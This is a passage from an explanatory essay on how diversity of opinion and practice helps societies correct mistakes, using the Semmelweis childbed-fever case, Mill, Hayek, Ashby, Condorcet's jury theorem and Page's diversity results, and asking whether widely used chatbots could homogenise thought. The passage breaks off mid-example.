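# Diversity of thought and action as a means of correcting a society's mistakes, and the effect of homogenising technologies

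## What must happen for a society to correct a mistake?

Every society has some false beliefs and harmful practices without knowing which they are. Course-correction happens when its members notice that a belief, practice or policy is mistaken and change it. Many thinkers have held that this depends on diversity, including John Stuart Mill, who argued from the fact that anybody can be wrong. If everybody thinks and acts alike, nobody is well placed to notice a mistake or to show what happens when people act differently.

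The worry about technology is more recent. Millions of people now take their questions and drafts to the same few chatbots. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review work in linguistics, psychology and computer science. They argue that these systems risk making people more alike in how they write, what they see and how they reason, and that groups will think less well as a result. If they are right, a chatbot could help each of its users and still make their society worse at finding its mistakes.

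The argument is hard to assess in this general form because it leaves out how differences between people help to correct a mistake, and at what stage.

### Four steps

Before a society can correct a harmful practice, somebody has to notice a bad result. An alternative has to exist, in use somewhere or at least as an idea. People have to compare it with the current practice. Then enough of them, or the ones with authority, have to switch.

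Noticing a mistake and finding an alternative both draw on differences between people. Someone who has only seen a hospital where one patient in ten dies may think all hospitals are like that, while a visitor from a hospital where one in a hundred dies would be appalled. An alternative is, almost by definition, something that not everybody is doing.

To compare outcomes, however, people must count the same events in the same way and agree on which outcome is worse. Unusual training or an unusual way of thinking can still help someone find the right explanation, but if two clinics record deaths by different rules, originality will not settle which is safer.

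Switching to a better practice depends mostly on institutions, such as journals that print the result, officials who can order a change, and colleagues willing to hear that they were wrong. It also depends on selection, which is anything that makes better practices spread and worse ones disappear, such as argument, votes, prices or survival. Without selection, even a very diverse society can keep bad practices alongside good ones indefinitely.

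The steps need not come in this order. In Vienna, an alternative to the practice that was spreading childbed fever was in daily use for years before anybody understood that the practice was harmful.

### Two maternity clinics

Childbed fever, or puerperal fever, is an infection that follows childbirth. It killed many women in the hospitals of the early nineteenth century. The free maternity hospital in Vienna had two clinics, and until 1840 both trained medical students and midwives. In October of that year an imperial decree sent all the male students, the future doctors, to the first clinic and all the female students, the future midwives, to the second.

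The women giving birth had little choice of clinic. Admissions switched from one clinic to the other every afternoon at four, except that the first clinic took everybody for forty-eight hours from Friday to Sunday. *Semmelweis I (1861)*, an entry in the James Lind Library, calls the arrangement a natural experiment, meaning that circumstances, not a researcher, had sorted similar people into groups that received different treatment.

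Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, became assistant in the first clinic in 1846. The death rates come from his account, *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (2008), an English reprint of extracts from his 1861 book.

| Period | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1839, students still mixed | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| 1841–46 | 9.9% (1,989 deaths in 20,042 births) | 3.9% (691 in 17,791) |
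| 1846 alone | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| June–December 1847, after washing began | 3.0% (56 in 1,841) | 1.0% (32 in 3,306, whole year) |
| 1848 | 1.3% (45 in 3,556) | 1.3% (43 in 3,219) |

(The extracts give the second clinic's average for 1841–46 as 3.38%. That is a slip; the totals printed beside it work out at 3.88%.)

People noticed the mistake because they had to explain a lasting difference in deaths between two clinics in one hospital. According to *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever* (1852), an early English-language notice of the discovery, deaths had been frightful all along, but about equally so in both clinics. A few years after a decree separated the students, the gap had grown so wide that the government appointed a committee to investigate. The decree cannot explain the whole gap, because the death rates for 1840 were already 9.2% and 2.7%, and the decree came only in October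 of that year.

The hospital's earlier records were also a warning. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) re-analysed them in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* and found that in a typical year between 1784 and 1822 only 0.8% of the women died. Deaths rose after 1823, when the hospital began dissecting the dead to find out what had killed them, a practice called pathological anatomy. But comparing decades is a weak way to find a cause, because so much else changes. The two clinics were easier to compare because they stood side by side, in the same city and the same weather.

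The second clinic also served as the alternative, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. Its pupils took no part in autopsies, while doctors and students in the first clinic went from the corpses to the women in labour.

Comparing the clinics took far longer than noticing the gap, because they differed in many ways. According to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*, a royal commission in 1846 blamed foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen. Semmelweis tested the differences one by one. He had women in the first clinic deliver lying on their sides because the second clinic did so, but the deaths continued. According to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025), he also asked the priest who brought the last sacrament to stop ringing his bell on the way through the wards, in case terror was killing the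 patients, but that made no difference either. Overcrowding could not be the cause, since the second clinic was more crowded.

In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. His body showed the same signs of disease as those of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying what he called cadaverous particles on their hands, and from the middle of May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining a patient. Stang and colleagues put the first clinic's death rate at 11.3% from July 1840 to October 1846 and at 2.0% from June 1847 to February 1849.

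The death rate had already dropped to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847, before any washing, so washing cannot account for that drop. Semmelweis's explanation was that Breit was the assistant in those months, and that Breit and his students rarely went near the autopsy room. Semmelweis, who dissected constantly, returned on 20 March, and in April 18.3% of the women died. He wrote that "only God knows" how many patients he had sent early to their graves.

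The two groups of women also differed. The first clinic had a terrible reputation, and healthier women were probably better able to time their arrival to avoid it, which would exaggerate the gap in mortality. Mass transfers of dying women to other wards hid some of the first clinic's deaths, which would understate the gap. Semmelweis maintained that these transfers stopped once washing began. Stang and colleagues calculate that if the transfers had continued, the clinic would have had to hide about 360 more deaths in 1848 to bring the rate back to that of 1846. They consider this unrealistic, so the fall in mortality looks real.

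### Why the evidence did not settle it

By the end of 1848, doctors in Vienna could see the fault in their practice, had an alternative that worked, and had a year of records in which the two maternity clinics' death rates were about equal. Most senior obstetricians in Europe remained unconvinced.

The way the news got out was partly to blame. A supporter, Ferdinand von Hebra, published the results in late 1847, when the death rate since washing began was 3.0%. Semmelweis later claimed that this was already better than the second clinic's rate, which is wrong by his own figures. The rate for the five months before washing also appeared to be only 5.6%. Lynøe and colleagues trace that number to a probable error in the table for February, which gives 912 births where there should have been 312. With the error removed, the earlier rate is 7.8%. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, attributed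 the improvement to statistical fluctuation, and Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, attributed it to natural variation. Given the numbers they had, neither explanation was foolish. Semmelweis did not publish the far better results of 1848 until 1861.

Other obstacles had little to do with numbers. Doctors who accepted the finding also had to accept that they had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. When Josef Skoda, an ally, persuaded the medical faculty to set up a commission of inquiry in 1848, Klein protested and the ministry stopped it from starting work.

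Historians still disagree about the main reason Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, hold that critics objected mainly to the logic of his proof, which took the fall in deaths after handwashing began as evidence that handwashing had caused it. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2022) argues that he was never as good a reasoner as legend has it, which would make his rejection unsurprising. Stang and colleagues add that he had no germ theory to offer in place of the accepted theories, and that he insulted his opponents. On any of these accounts, doctors in Vienna had an alternative to consider, and the difficulty lay in comparing it with existing practice and switching to it.

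The resistance was also less complete than in the popular story. Lynøe and colleagues report that many clinics adopted the washing while rejecting the theory behind it, and that doctors in the British Isles, where the idea of contagion had found early acceptance, were already using it. In Vienna, the first clinic's death rate was back up to 9.1% in 1854. Semmelweis suspected that his successors had neglected the washing. They may have, but 6.2% of the second clinic's patients also died that year, so careless washing by the doctors is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

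### Different kinds of difference

"Diversity" covers several things, and the Vienna case pulls them apart.

Diversity of thought means differences in what people believe, value or consider, and in how they reason. Diversity of action means differences in what people, groups or countries do, so that others can compare the results. People in Vienna had many explanations for childbed fever, from bad air to wounded modesty. But however varied their opinions, if the staff of both clinics had gone straight from the morgue to the ward, there would have been no different practices to compare. Diversity of action exposed the fault, but nobody could explain it for years because nobody had proposed the right cause.

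A count of opinions does not show whether people's errors are independent. Errors are independent if one person's being wrong makes it no more likely that the next person is wrong too. They are correlated if mistakes tend to occur together, and then one person's judgement is a poor check on another's. The commission's members and the other doctors disagreed about a great deal, but they were all wrong on the point that mattered. Elsewhere, Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen in 1795 and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843 had rightly suspected that the birth attendant carried the disease.

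It also matters whether the variety lies within groups or between them. Before the 1840 decree, each clinic had both medical students and midwives, so the two clinics were much alike. The decree made each clinic more uniform but the two clinics more different from each other, and the lasting gap in deaths between them dates from then. Someone who measured only the variety within each clinic would have recorded a loss of diversity.

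Anyone who measures the effect of a technology can make the same mistake. A chatbot may well show each user more points of view than they would otherwise have met. Sourati and colleagues grant that a chatbot can simulate a wider range of perspectives than any single person, though its range may still be narrower than that of a real group of people. Individuals could therefore become broader in their thinking while towns, professions and countries become more alike.

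### From clinics to chatbots

Applying this argument to technology requires two terms. Homogenisation is a fall in the differences between people, groups or the things they produce. Lock-in is a state in which a belief, value or practice dominates and is very hard to displace. People who worry about homogenisation fear lock-in most, because a mistake that is locked in may never face competition from an alternative.

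A mass-deployed system is a single technology, such as a search engine or a chatbot, that a large share of a population uses. Chatbots use language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write new text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Developers then usually train the model further to give the kinds of answers that human or automated raters prefer, which is called preference tuning.

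The case against these systems is often made in one breath, as though evidence that chatbot users write similar essays were already evidence that their society will overlook its errors. It is not. Two clinics whose doctors wrote identical prose could still have differed in whether anybody washed their hands. Sourati and colleagues mostly review studies of whether language models narrow expression and thought, and for the value of diversity to groups they rely largely on earlier work. The argument needs three separate claims, and it fails if any one of them does:

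1. Correction needs variety. Societies whose members think and act differently find and undo more of their mistakes than they would if they were more uniform, even after allowing for the shared standards and institutions that correction also requires.
2. Mass-deployed systems reduce variety. People who use the same system become more alike than they would have been without it, and the effect is large enough to show across a population.
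3. The variety lost is the kind that correction needs. What disappears includes differences in what people notice, believe and try, or the independence of their errors, and is not confined to differences in style that never helped anyone find a mistake.

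## Where did the idea that variety corrects error come from?

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill published the best-known version of the argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He was puzzled that people hold as many sensible opinions as they do, because he thought that on any subject that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge at all and the hundredth is only better by comparison. His answer was that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He concluded that we can rely on human judgement only while we keep the means of correcting it at hand.

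Some later writers thought that elections eliminate mistakes, while others thought that market prices or survival do. They also disagreed about whether different opinions are enough or people must live and act differently too.

### Why listen to an opinion that almost everyone rejects?

Mill's second chapter defends the right to state any opinion, however unpopular, by asking what people lose when they silence it.

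If a suppressed opinion is true, the people who suppress it lose the chance to find out that they were wrong. Mill accepted that they might feel certain, but objected to their deciding the question for everybody else without letting them hear the other side, which he called an assumption of infallibility. He anticipated the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on the strength of opinions that may be wrong, so they should also be able to suppress doctrines they honestly think dangerous. He answered that presuming an opinion true because every attempt to refute it has failed is very different from presuming it true in order to forbid the attempts. His example was Newton's physics, which people could trust as much as they did only because anyone was free to challenge it, as Einstein successfully did about fifty years after Mill wrote.

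Mill thought false opinions were worth hearing too, because people who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice, and forget first the reasons for it and eventually what it means. Most often, he thought, the accepted and rejected opinions each contain part of the truth, and dissenters supply the part that everybody else has missed.

He did not think that experience alone could correct mistakes. "Very few facts are able to tell their own story", he wrote, and the death rates in Vienna support his claim.

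Mill called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought a true opinion's one advantage was that people would generally keep rediscovering it until it appeared at a time when it could survive. Childbed fever fits this pattern rather well, since Gordon, Holmes and Semmelweis each came in turn to suspect that birth attendants were spreading it.

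### Experiments of living

In chapter III of *On Liberty*, Mill extended the argument from opinions to conduct. He argued that because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, there should be "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions. People could then learn what a way of life is worth by seeing someone try it.

He added the condition that people must experiment at their own risk and leave others alone. This protects someone who wants to join a commune or give up meat, but it does not obviously protect a doctor who wants to try a new way of delivering babies. Many of the practices that a society most needs to correct also affect other people.

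Mill also offered some history. Europe had kept improving, he held, because its individuals, classes and nations were so unlike one another and had tried so many paths. China had stood still for thousands of years because it had succeeded in making its people alike. As history this is poor. (In 1859 China was in the middle of the Taiping Rebellion, whose leaders wanted to overthrow the dynasty and a good many of its customs.) But it is an early statement of the worry about homogenisation, and Mill went on to say what was causing it in England. Different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods had once lived in different worlds, and now they read, heard and saw much the same things. He blamed several forces:

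- political changes that raised the low and lowered the high
- the spread of education, which gave everyone the same stock of facts and sentiments
- better communications, which brought people from distant places into contact and made it easier to move house
- commerce and manufacturing, which gave every class the same ambitions
- the growing power of public opinion over the state, which he thought stronger than all the others, because it left nonconformists with no powerful protectors

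Mill favoured wider education and did not oppose railways, but he feared that each improvement on the list would make people more alike as a side effect, and that they would soon be unable even to imagine being different. That last effect is close to what later writers call lock-in. Mill gave no measurements, and his evidence was his own impression of England plus a similar remark by Tocqueville about France.

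Mill's two chapters are also in tension. In chapter II, he argues that people correct their errors by meeting those who disagree with them, which better communications make easier. But in chapter III, the same contact gradually reduces disagreement, and he never worked out how much contact is too much.

### Stephen's objections

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer and journalist who later became a judge, wrote the sharpest reply to Mill. According to Julia Stapleton in *First of the Month*, he was sympathetic to Mill's book at first but came to distrust it over the next thirteen years, the last three of which he spent in India. He published *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* as a book in March 1873, and Mill died that May without answering it.

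Stephen agreed that there are many kinds of goodness but denied that variety is good in itself. He wrote that a nation of sober people would be less diverse than one in which half the people were habitual drunkards, but happier and more progressive.

That is true, and a defender of Mill can accept it. We know that sobriety is better because people have tried both. Mill's case for variety concerns questions that nobody has settled yet, and he wanted diversity only until people became much better at seeing all sides of the truth. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improved. Still, the example weakens any argument based only on the number of differences, because some differences are just leftover mistakes.

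Stephen also attacked the point about infallibility. He argued that Parliament might have many good reasons not to make it a crime to deny that London Bridge exists, but such a law would not weaken the proof that the bridge is there, and the legislators would not be claiming to be infallible. People can therefore be rationally sure of some things whether or not others are free to contradict them. Stephen seems right here, and Mill's claim that rational assurance always requires this freedom is too strong. A defender of Mill can still claim that free criticism matters where the evidence is disputed or hard to get. This narrower claim gives up little, because people don't need free criticism to establish facts as obvious as the bridge's existence.

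Stephen disagreed with Mill most deeply about what moves people. He thought that only a small minority ever change their conduct because of an argument, and that conduct is governed mostly by law, religion and the fear of what the neighbours will say. Stephen valued that fear highly, according to Stuart Warner's foreword in Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993). He thought it restrained people from far more acts than the criminal law did, and that without it most of them would drift into idleness. Mill regarded the same pressure as the greatest threat to individuality.

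Force can spread an error as easily as a truth, but Stephen has a point about the last of the four steps in correcting a mistake, the switch to something better. Semmelweis got his students to wash their hands by requiring it, not by persuading them.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed the book that year and was mostly unimpressed. Stephen argued by turns against Mill and against the followers of Auguste Comte, without noticing that they disagreed with each other. But Sidgwick's *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* conceded that Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*, because Mill had tried to justify absolute rules by a utilitarian method that cannot support them. Stephen preferred to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of liberty case by case. On that view, the value of variety also has to be judged by examining each case.

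### Governments that experiment

Mill had left a gap where people's conduct affects others, and the American philosopher John Dewey started there. In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) defined a public as everyone who is indirectly affected by other people's dealings, and seriously enough that somebody has to look after their interests. They first have to find out what is happening to them. Dewey regarded democracy as a way of finding out, through a form of social inquiry in which ordinary people have evidence that experts lack. For example, a shoemaker may be the best judge of how to mend a shoe, but he has to learn from the wearer where it pinches.

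The Viennese women who tried to avoid the first clinic knew where the trouble was, but the royal commission apparently did not learn much from them. Festenstein (2019), in *Does Dewey have an "epistemic argument" for democracy?*, finds this concern throughout Dewey's writings. Dewey held that hierarchy and class division distort what a society knows about itself, and that democracy can counteract the distortion.

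Dewey wanted people to treat each policy as a working hypothesis, trying it out, watching it closely and revising it based on the results. He was also more hopeful than Mill about communications. The telegraph and the railway had made people depend on strangers without giving them any shared understanding of that dependence, and his remedy was more and better communication.

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, took a similar view in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), but he cared more about the size of the experiment. He recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which a government picks an urgent evil and tries one limited reform, such as a scheme of unemployment insurance. If the reform fails, it does little damage, and the government can adjust or drop it. A planner who rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint changes everything at once and cannot tell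 which change had which effect. The rebuilding also takes years, during which many people will complain. The planner has to ignore or silence most of them to finish, and so shuts out the reports of failure he needs.

Popper thought the great merit of democracy was that citizens could get rid of a bad government without bloodshed. This requires only that a majority be able to dismiss rulers whose policies have gone wrong, not that the majority be wise.

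Neither Dewey's scheme nor Popper's strictly requires different places to do different things at the same time. A perfectly uniform country could try one policy after another, but it would have to compare one period with the next, which gives weaker evidence than comparing two clinics side by side. Small reforms can also miss improvements that only work if people change several things together.

### Prices and local knowledge

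Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, doubted that any inquiry run from the centre could gather the relevant facts. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a ship that is sailing half empty, a machine standing idle, or a supplier who can't be trusted this month. The people who have this knowledge often cannot put it into a form a planner could use, and even if they could, it would be out of date by the time they did.

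Hayek's best-known example is tin. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a large mine closes, the price rises and tin users all over the world start to economise. Hardly any of them need to know why tin has become scarce. They combine what they know by each reacting to the same price.

This argument is about knowledge that somebody already has. Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English version of a 1968 lecture, went further and treated competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or at least unused. Nobody knows in advance which product people will want or which method is cheapest. Different firms bet on different answers, and profits and losses show who was right. Hayek said that if we already knew the answers, competition would be a very wasteful way of arriving at the right products and methods. Witt (2013), in *Competition as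 an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, likewise separates two parts of the case for markets, the use of scattered knowledge and the creation of new knowledge. Variety matters more to the creation of new knowledge, because that requires firms to act differently.

Hayek admitted that we cannot check how well competition has worked in a particular case, because we would have to know the facts that it was supposed to discover. At most, we can compare societies that rely on competition more with societies that rely on it less.

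Prices also sometimes carry no useful information. Vienna's maternity hospital was free, so although many of the women there knew that the first clinic was dangerous, it lost no income when they managed to avoid it.

### Blind variation

By 1960 the same pattern had turned up in politics, economics and biology. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" that it underlies every real gain in knowledge. He argued that such gains require a way of producing variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping and copying the ones selected. Campbell later remarked that keeping variations conflicts with producing new ones. For example, a group that copies its best practice perfectly no longer produces alternatives.

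The word "blind" is contentious. A variation is blind if nobody had grounds for thinking that it would work better than the others. It need not be random. A radar beam sweeping the whole sky in a regular pattern is blind, because its operators do not know beforehand where the aircraft is. The Viennese decree of 1840 was also blind, because the officials behind it were not testing a theory of infection.

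Critics replied that inventors and scientists plainly do have some idea of where to look. More than fifty years later the dispute was still going, and the psychologist Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suspected that neither side had defined its terms. He gave each idea three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability *p* that the person would think of it at the start, its eventual usefulness *u*, and the person's prior knowledge *v* of that usefulness. Then

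sightedness = *p* × *u* × *v*

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Two ideas might both turn out to be fully useful (*u* = 1). One is the standard remedy, which comes to mind at once and which everybody knows to work (*p* = 0.9, *v* = 0.9). Its sightedness is 0.81 and its creativity is 0.01. The other is an idea that hardly anyone would have and whose value nobody could foresee (*p* = 0.1, *v* = 0.1). Its sightedness is 0.01 and its creativity is 0.81.

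This clarifies what people were arguing about, but the inverse relation between creativity and sightedness comes largely from the definitions, so it doesn't show how often real discoverers work without foresight. For a society, it suggests only that the less people can foresee which alternatives will work, the more of them they have to try.

### How much variety is enough?

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, tried to quantify the idea that variety corrects error. He was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is about regulators. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, and "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

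Imagine a dial with six positions, 0 to 5, arranged in a circle. Each morning something moves the needle to any one of the six, and an operator wants it back at 0. If she can move it forward by anything from 0 to 5 steps, she always succeeds. Now suppose that she can move it by only 0, 1 or 2 steps. From 4, 5 and 0 she can still get it to 0. From 1, 2 and 3 the best that she can do is to bring it to 3 every time. Six disturbances divided by three responses leaves two outcomes, and no amount of cleverness will get her down to one. In general, if different disturbances always lead to different results under the same response, then

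number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby's slogan for this, which the Cybernetics Society reprints in a collection of his sayings, was "only variety can destroy variety".

The slogan is much weaker than a proof that societies need diversity, though people often quote it as one. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the counterexample of a bacterium that can only move more randomly or less randomly, yet finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. The formula's condition often fails because many disturbances die away or have the same remedy.

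Ashby's law also concerns the number of responses available, regardless of who has them. One operator with six moves does as well as six operators with one move each. The law therefore cannot show that a society of varied people will regulate itself better than a uniform society with a detailed instruction manual. That conclusion requires Dewey's or Hayek's argument that nobody could write the manual because no one person has the necessary knowledge.

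### Three accounts of how democracies learn

In *The Epistemology of Democracy*, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2006) compared several of these ideas by asking which of three models best explains how democratic institutions acquire knowledge.

The voting account rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is right more often than not and they judge independently. Anderson objects that real democracies are full of parties, newspapers and arguments, all of which make votes less independent. Under this model, discussion therefore seems to make the majority less reliable. The model also gives no role to people who still disagree after the vote, since they are most likely wrong.

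The problem-solving account draws on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. But the model ends when the group reaches its answer, so it doesn't cover what happens if that answer turns out badly.

Anderson preferred Dewey's experimental account because it has a place for the variety of citizens, for discussion alongside voting, and for feedback. The feedback comes from regular elections, protests, and newspaper reports that a new policy is not working. On this account, dissent after a decision is useful because it is often the first sign that something has gone wrong. Her example was the village groups that manage forests in South Asia. Women gather much of the firewood and fodder and know things about the forest that the men do not, yet many of the groups kept them out of decisions and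 managed the forest worse as a result.

Fabienne Peter accepts part of this in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*. She argues that theories which judge democracy by whether it reaches the correct answer tend to treat lasting disagreement as a sign that somebody is mistaken, and so have trouble explaining why such disagreement might be productive.

Anderson's argument is about which model fits democratic institutions, and it does not establish how well those institutions work. A country can hold elections, tolerate protest and publish statistics, and still leave a bad policy in place for decades.

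### What does the selecting?

All these writers want alternatives, but they rely on different things to sort the good ones from the bad.

| | What varies | What selects |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | opinions and ways of living | argument, helped by experience |
| Dewey | citizens' experience, and policies over time | public discussion and votes, once the results are in |
| Popper | one limited reform after another | criticism, and elections that remove governments |
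| Hayek | the plans of firms and traders | prices, through profit and loss |
| Campbell | trials of any kind | survival, or a learned standard that stands in for it |
| Ashby | a regulator's responses | a goal fixed in advance |

The choice matters because each of these rewards something slightly different. The most persuasive opinion wins an argument. Buyers with money decide what sells, and majorities decide elections even when the result harms a minority. Survival favours whatever lasts and spreads, even a custom that makes everybody miserable. The economist Robin Hanson worries that modern cultures are no longer checked even by survival, a problem he calls "cultural drift".

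None of them worked well in Vienna, where argument failed, the mothers had no vote and paid nothing, and the hospital was in no danger of closing.

### Is it enough to think differently?

The voting and problem-solving accounts require only diversity of thought. People need different information or different ways of tackling a problem, but they can then all carry out the same decision. Mill thought people also need to live in different ways, as he argues in the third chapter of *On Liberty*. Hayek's account of competition requires firms to do different things. Dewey and Popper require people to act on a new idea at some point, though the whole country may do so together.

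Campbell thought that people could carry out some trials in their heads instead of acting them out. A chess player imagines moves and discards most of them, which is quicker than playing them and avoids lost games. But her standard for discarding them comes from games that somebody has played. Where that standard is good, thinking differently can replace a great deal of acting differently. The standard is least reliable on questions where a society has no experience, or where everybody has learned from the same experience. A doctor in the 1840s who tried out handwashing in his head, using the best medical theory of the day, would have concluded that it was a waste of time.

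## Why does a group of different people make smaller errors?

Two of the accounts of democracy that Anderson compared, the voting account and the problem-solving account, rest on theorems about groups doing simple tasks in which one answer is objectively better than the others. A crowd does well in such tasks when its members' mistakes cancel out, which requires that they don't all make the same mistakes.

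### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a theorem about majority voting in the eighteenth century. Suppose an odd number of people vote between two options, one of which is better. If they judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's advantage over a single voter grows as more people vote, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

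If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used this to argue that groups are more likely to decide correctly when more people take part. But when each voter is usually wrong, larger groups do worse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The senior doctors of Vienna would probably have voted wrongly on childbed fever in 1846, and including more of them would have made a correct decision even less likely.

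A majority vote is sometimes more accurate when the voters differ in ability. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares three-person juries whose members are right 70% of the time on average. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two members are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, the majority is always right.

Independence is harder to achieve. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) models its absence in a standard way, by adding an opinion leader. Each voter copies the leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose that the leader and voters judging alone are each right 60% of the time, and that voters copy the leader one time in five. When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the right answer only by ignoring the leader (80%) and judging correctly (60%), which happens 48% of the time. Because this is less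 than half, the majority in a large electorate will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is. Even with millions of voters, the majority will be right only about 60% of the time, no better than one voter.

The near-certainty predicted by the theorem no longer holds once people copy the leader more than one time in six. Karge shows that the correlation between two people's votes in this model is the square of the probability of copying, so copying one time in six gives a correlation of only 1/36, or about 0.03. A newspaper, textbook or chatbot that everybody consults has the same effect as a leader.

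Copying the leader can still be sensible. If the leader is right 95% of the time, the large electorate will be too, which is much more often than eleven independent voters would be. But the majority will also repeat every mistake the leader makes, even though four in five voters judge for themselves.

### How many independent opinions does a crowd contain?

When people guess a number instead of voting, a simple formula shows how much their dependence costs. Suppose that *n* people's errors are equally variable and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. Then the average of their guesses is as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent guesses:

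effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from adding up variances. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*. When errors are correlated, part of each error is common to everybody and does not cancel, so the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | A million people count as |
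|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people count as about 4.8 independent people, and a million count as about 5. No group, however large, can count as more than 1/ρ independent people. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) likewise showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller set of independent ones.

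Anyone who wants a better estimate should therefore look for people who err differently before looking for more people. With a hundred people, reducing the correlation from 0.2 to 0.05 more than triples the effective number, while adding another 999,900 people raises it from 4.8 to 5. (This is also why it matters whether different language models make the same mistakes.)

The formula leaves out shared bias. If everybody guesses 10% too low every time, averaging will not remove that bias, whatever the correlation between their other errors.

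### Page's identity

Scott Page, an American social scientist, popularised an equation that splits a crowd's error into two parts:

squared error of the average = mean squared individual error − variance of the guesses

Here the variance is the mean squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, which is 10 too high, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, with a mean of 966.7. The squared distances from 110 are 900, 100 and 1,600, so the variance is 866.7. The equation then gives 966.7 − 866.7 = 100, which is the squared error of the average.

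Because variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the mean squared error of its members. It can easily be larger than the squared error of the best member, who in this example was exactly right.

It is tempting to read the minus sign as proof that adding variety makes a group more accurate. That would follow only if the individual errors stayed the same, and a new guess usually changes both terms. Here is what happens when a fourth person joins the three:

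| Fourth guess | Mean squared individual error | Variance | Average guess | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 966.7 | 866.7 | 110 | 100 |
| 40 | 1,625 | 1,568.8 | 92.5 | 56.3 |
| 100 | 725 | 668.8 | 107.5 | 56.3 |
| 160 | 1,625 | 1,118.8 | 122.5 | 506.3 |

Suppose three people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, and their guesses average 110. Fourth guesses of 40 and 160 would be equally wrong, and either would add variety. But 40 would nearly halve the squared error of the average, because it offsets the other three guesses being too high overall, while 160 would multiply the squared error by about five. A fourth guess of 100 would reduce variety, yet it would help exactly as much as 40.

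People can look for others with different information or methods, whose errors are less likely to match their own. They can't deliberately choose someone who errs in the opposite direction, because they would need to know the answer already.

### Can a random team beat the best one?

Averaging suits guesses, but people usually solve problems by improving on each other's attempts. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The members of a team take turns, each starting from the solution where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve it. Their theorem makes these main assumptions:

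- Every solver ends on a solution at least as good as the one they started from.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution is not the best one, some kind of solver can improve it.
- One kind of solver does better on average than any other kind.
- The team comes from a very large pool with many copies of each kind.

If the pool and the team are large enough, a team picked at random will then beat an equally large team of the best individual performers. This is because the best performers in a huge pool are all alike and get stuck in the same places, while a large random team is likely to contain every kind of solver.

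In a toy version, a problem has four possible solutions, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, and the team is equally likely to start from any of them. Ann can get from 10 or 20 to 40 but gets stuck at 30. Bob gets stuck at 10 and 20 but can get from 30 to 40. Working alone, Ann averages 37.5 points and Bob 27.5.

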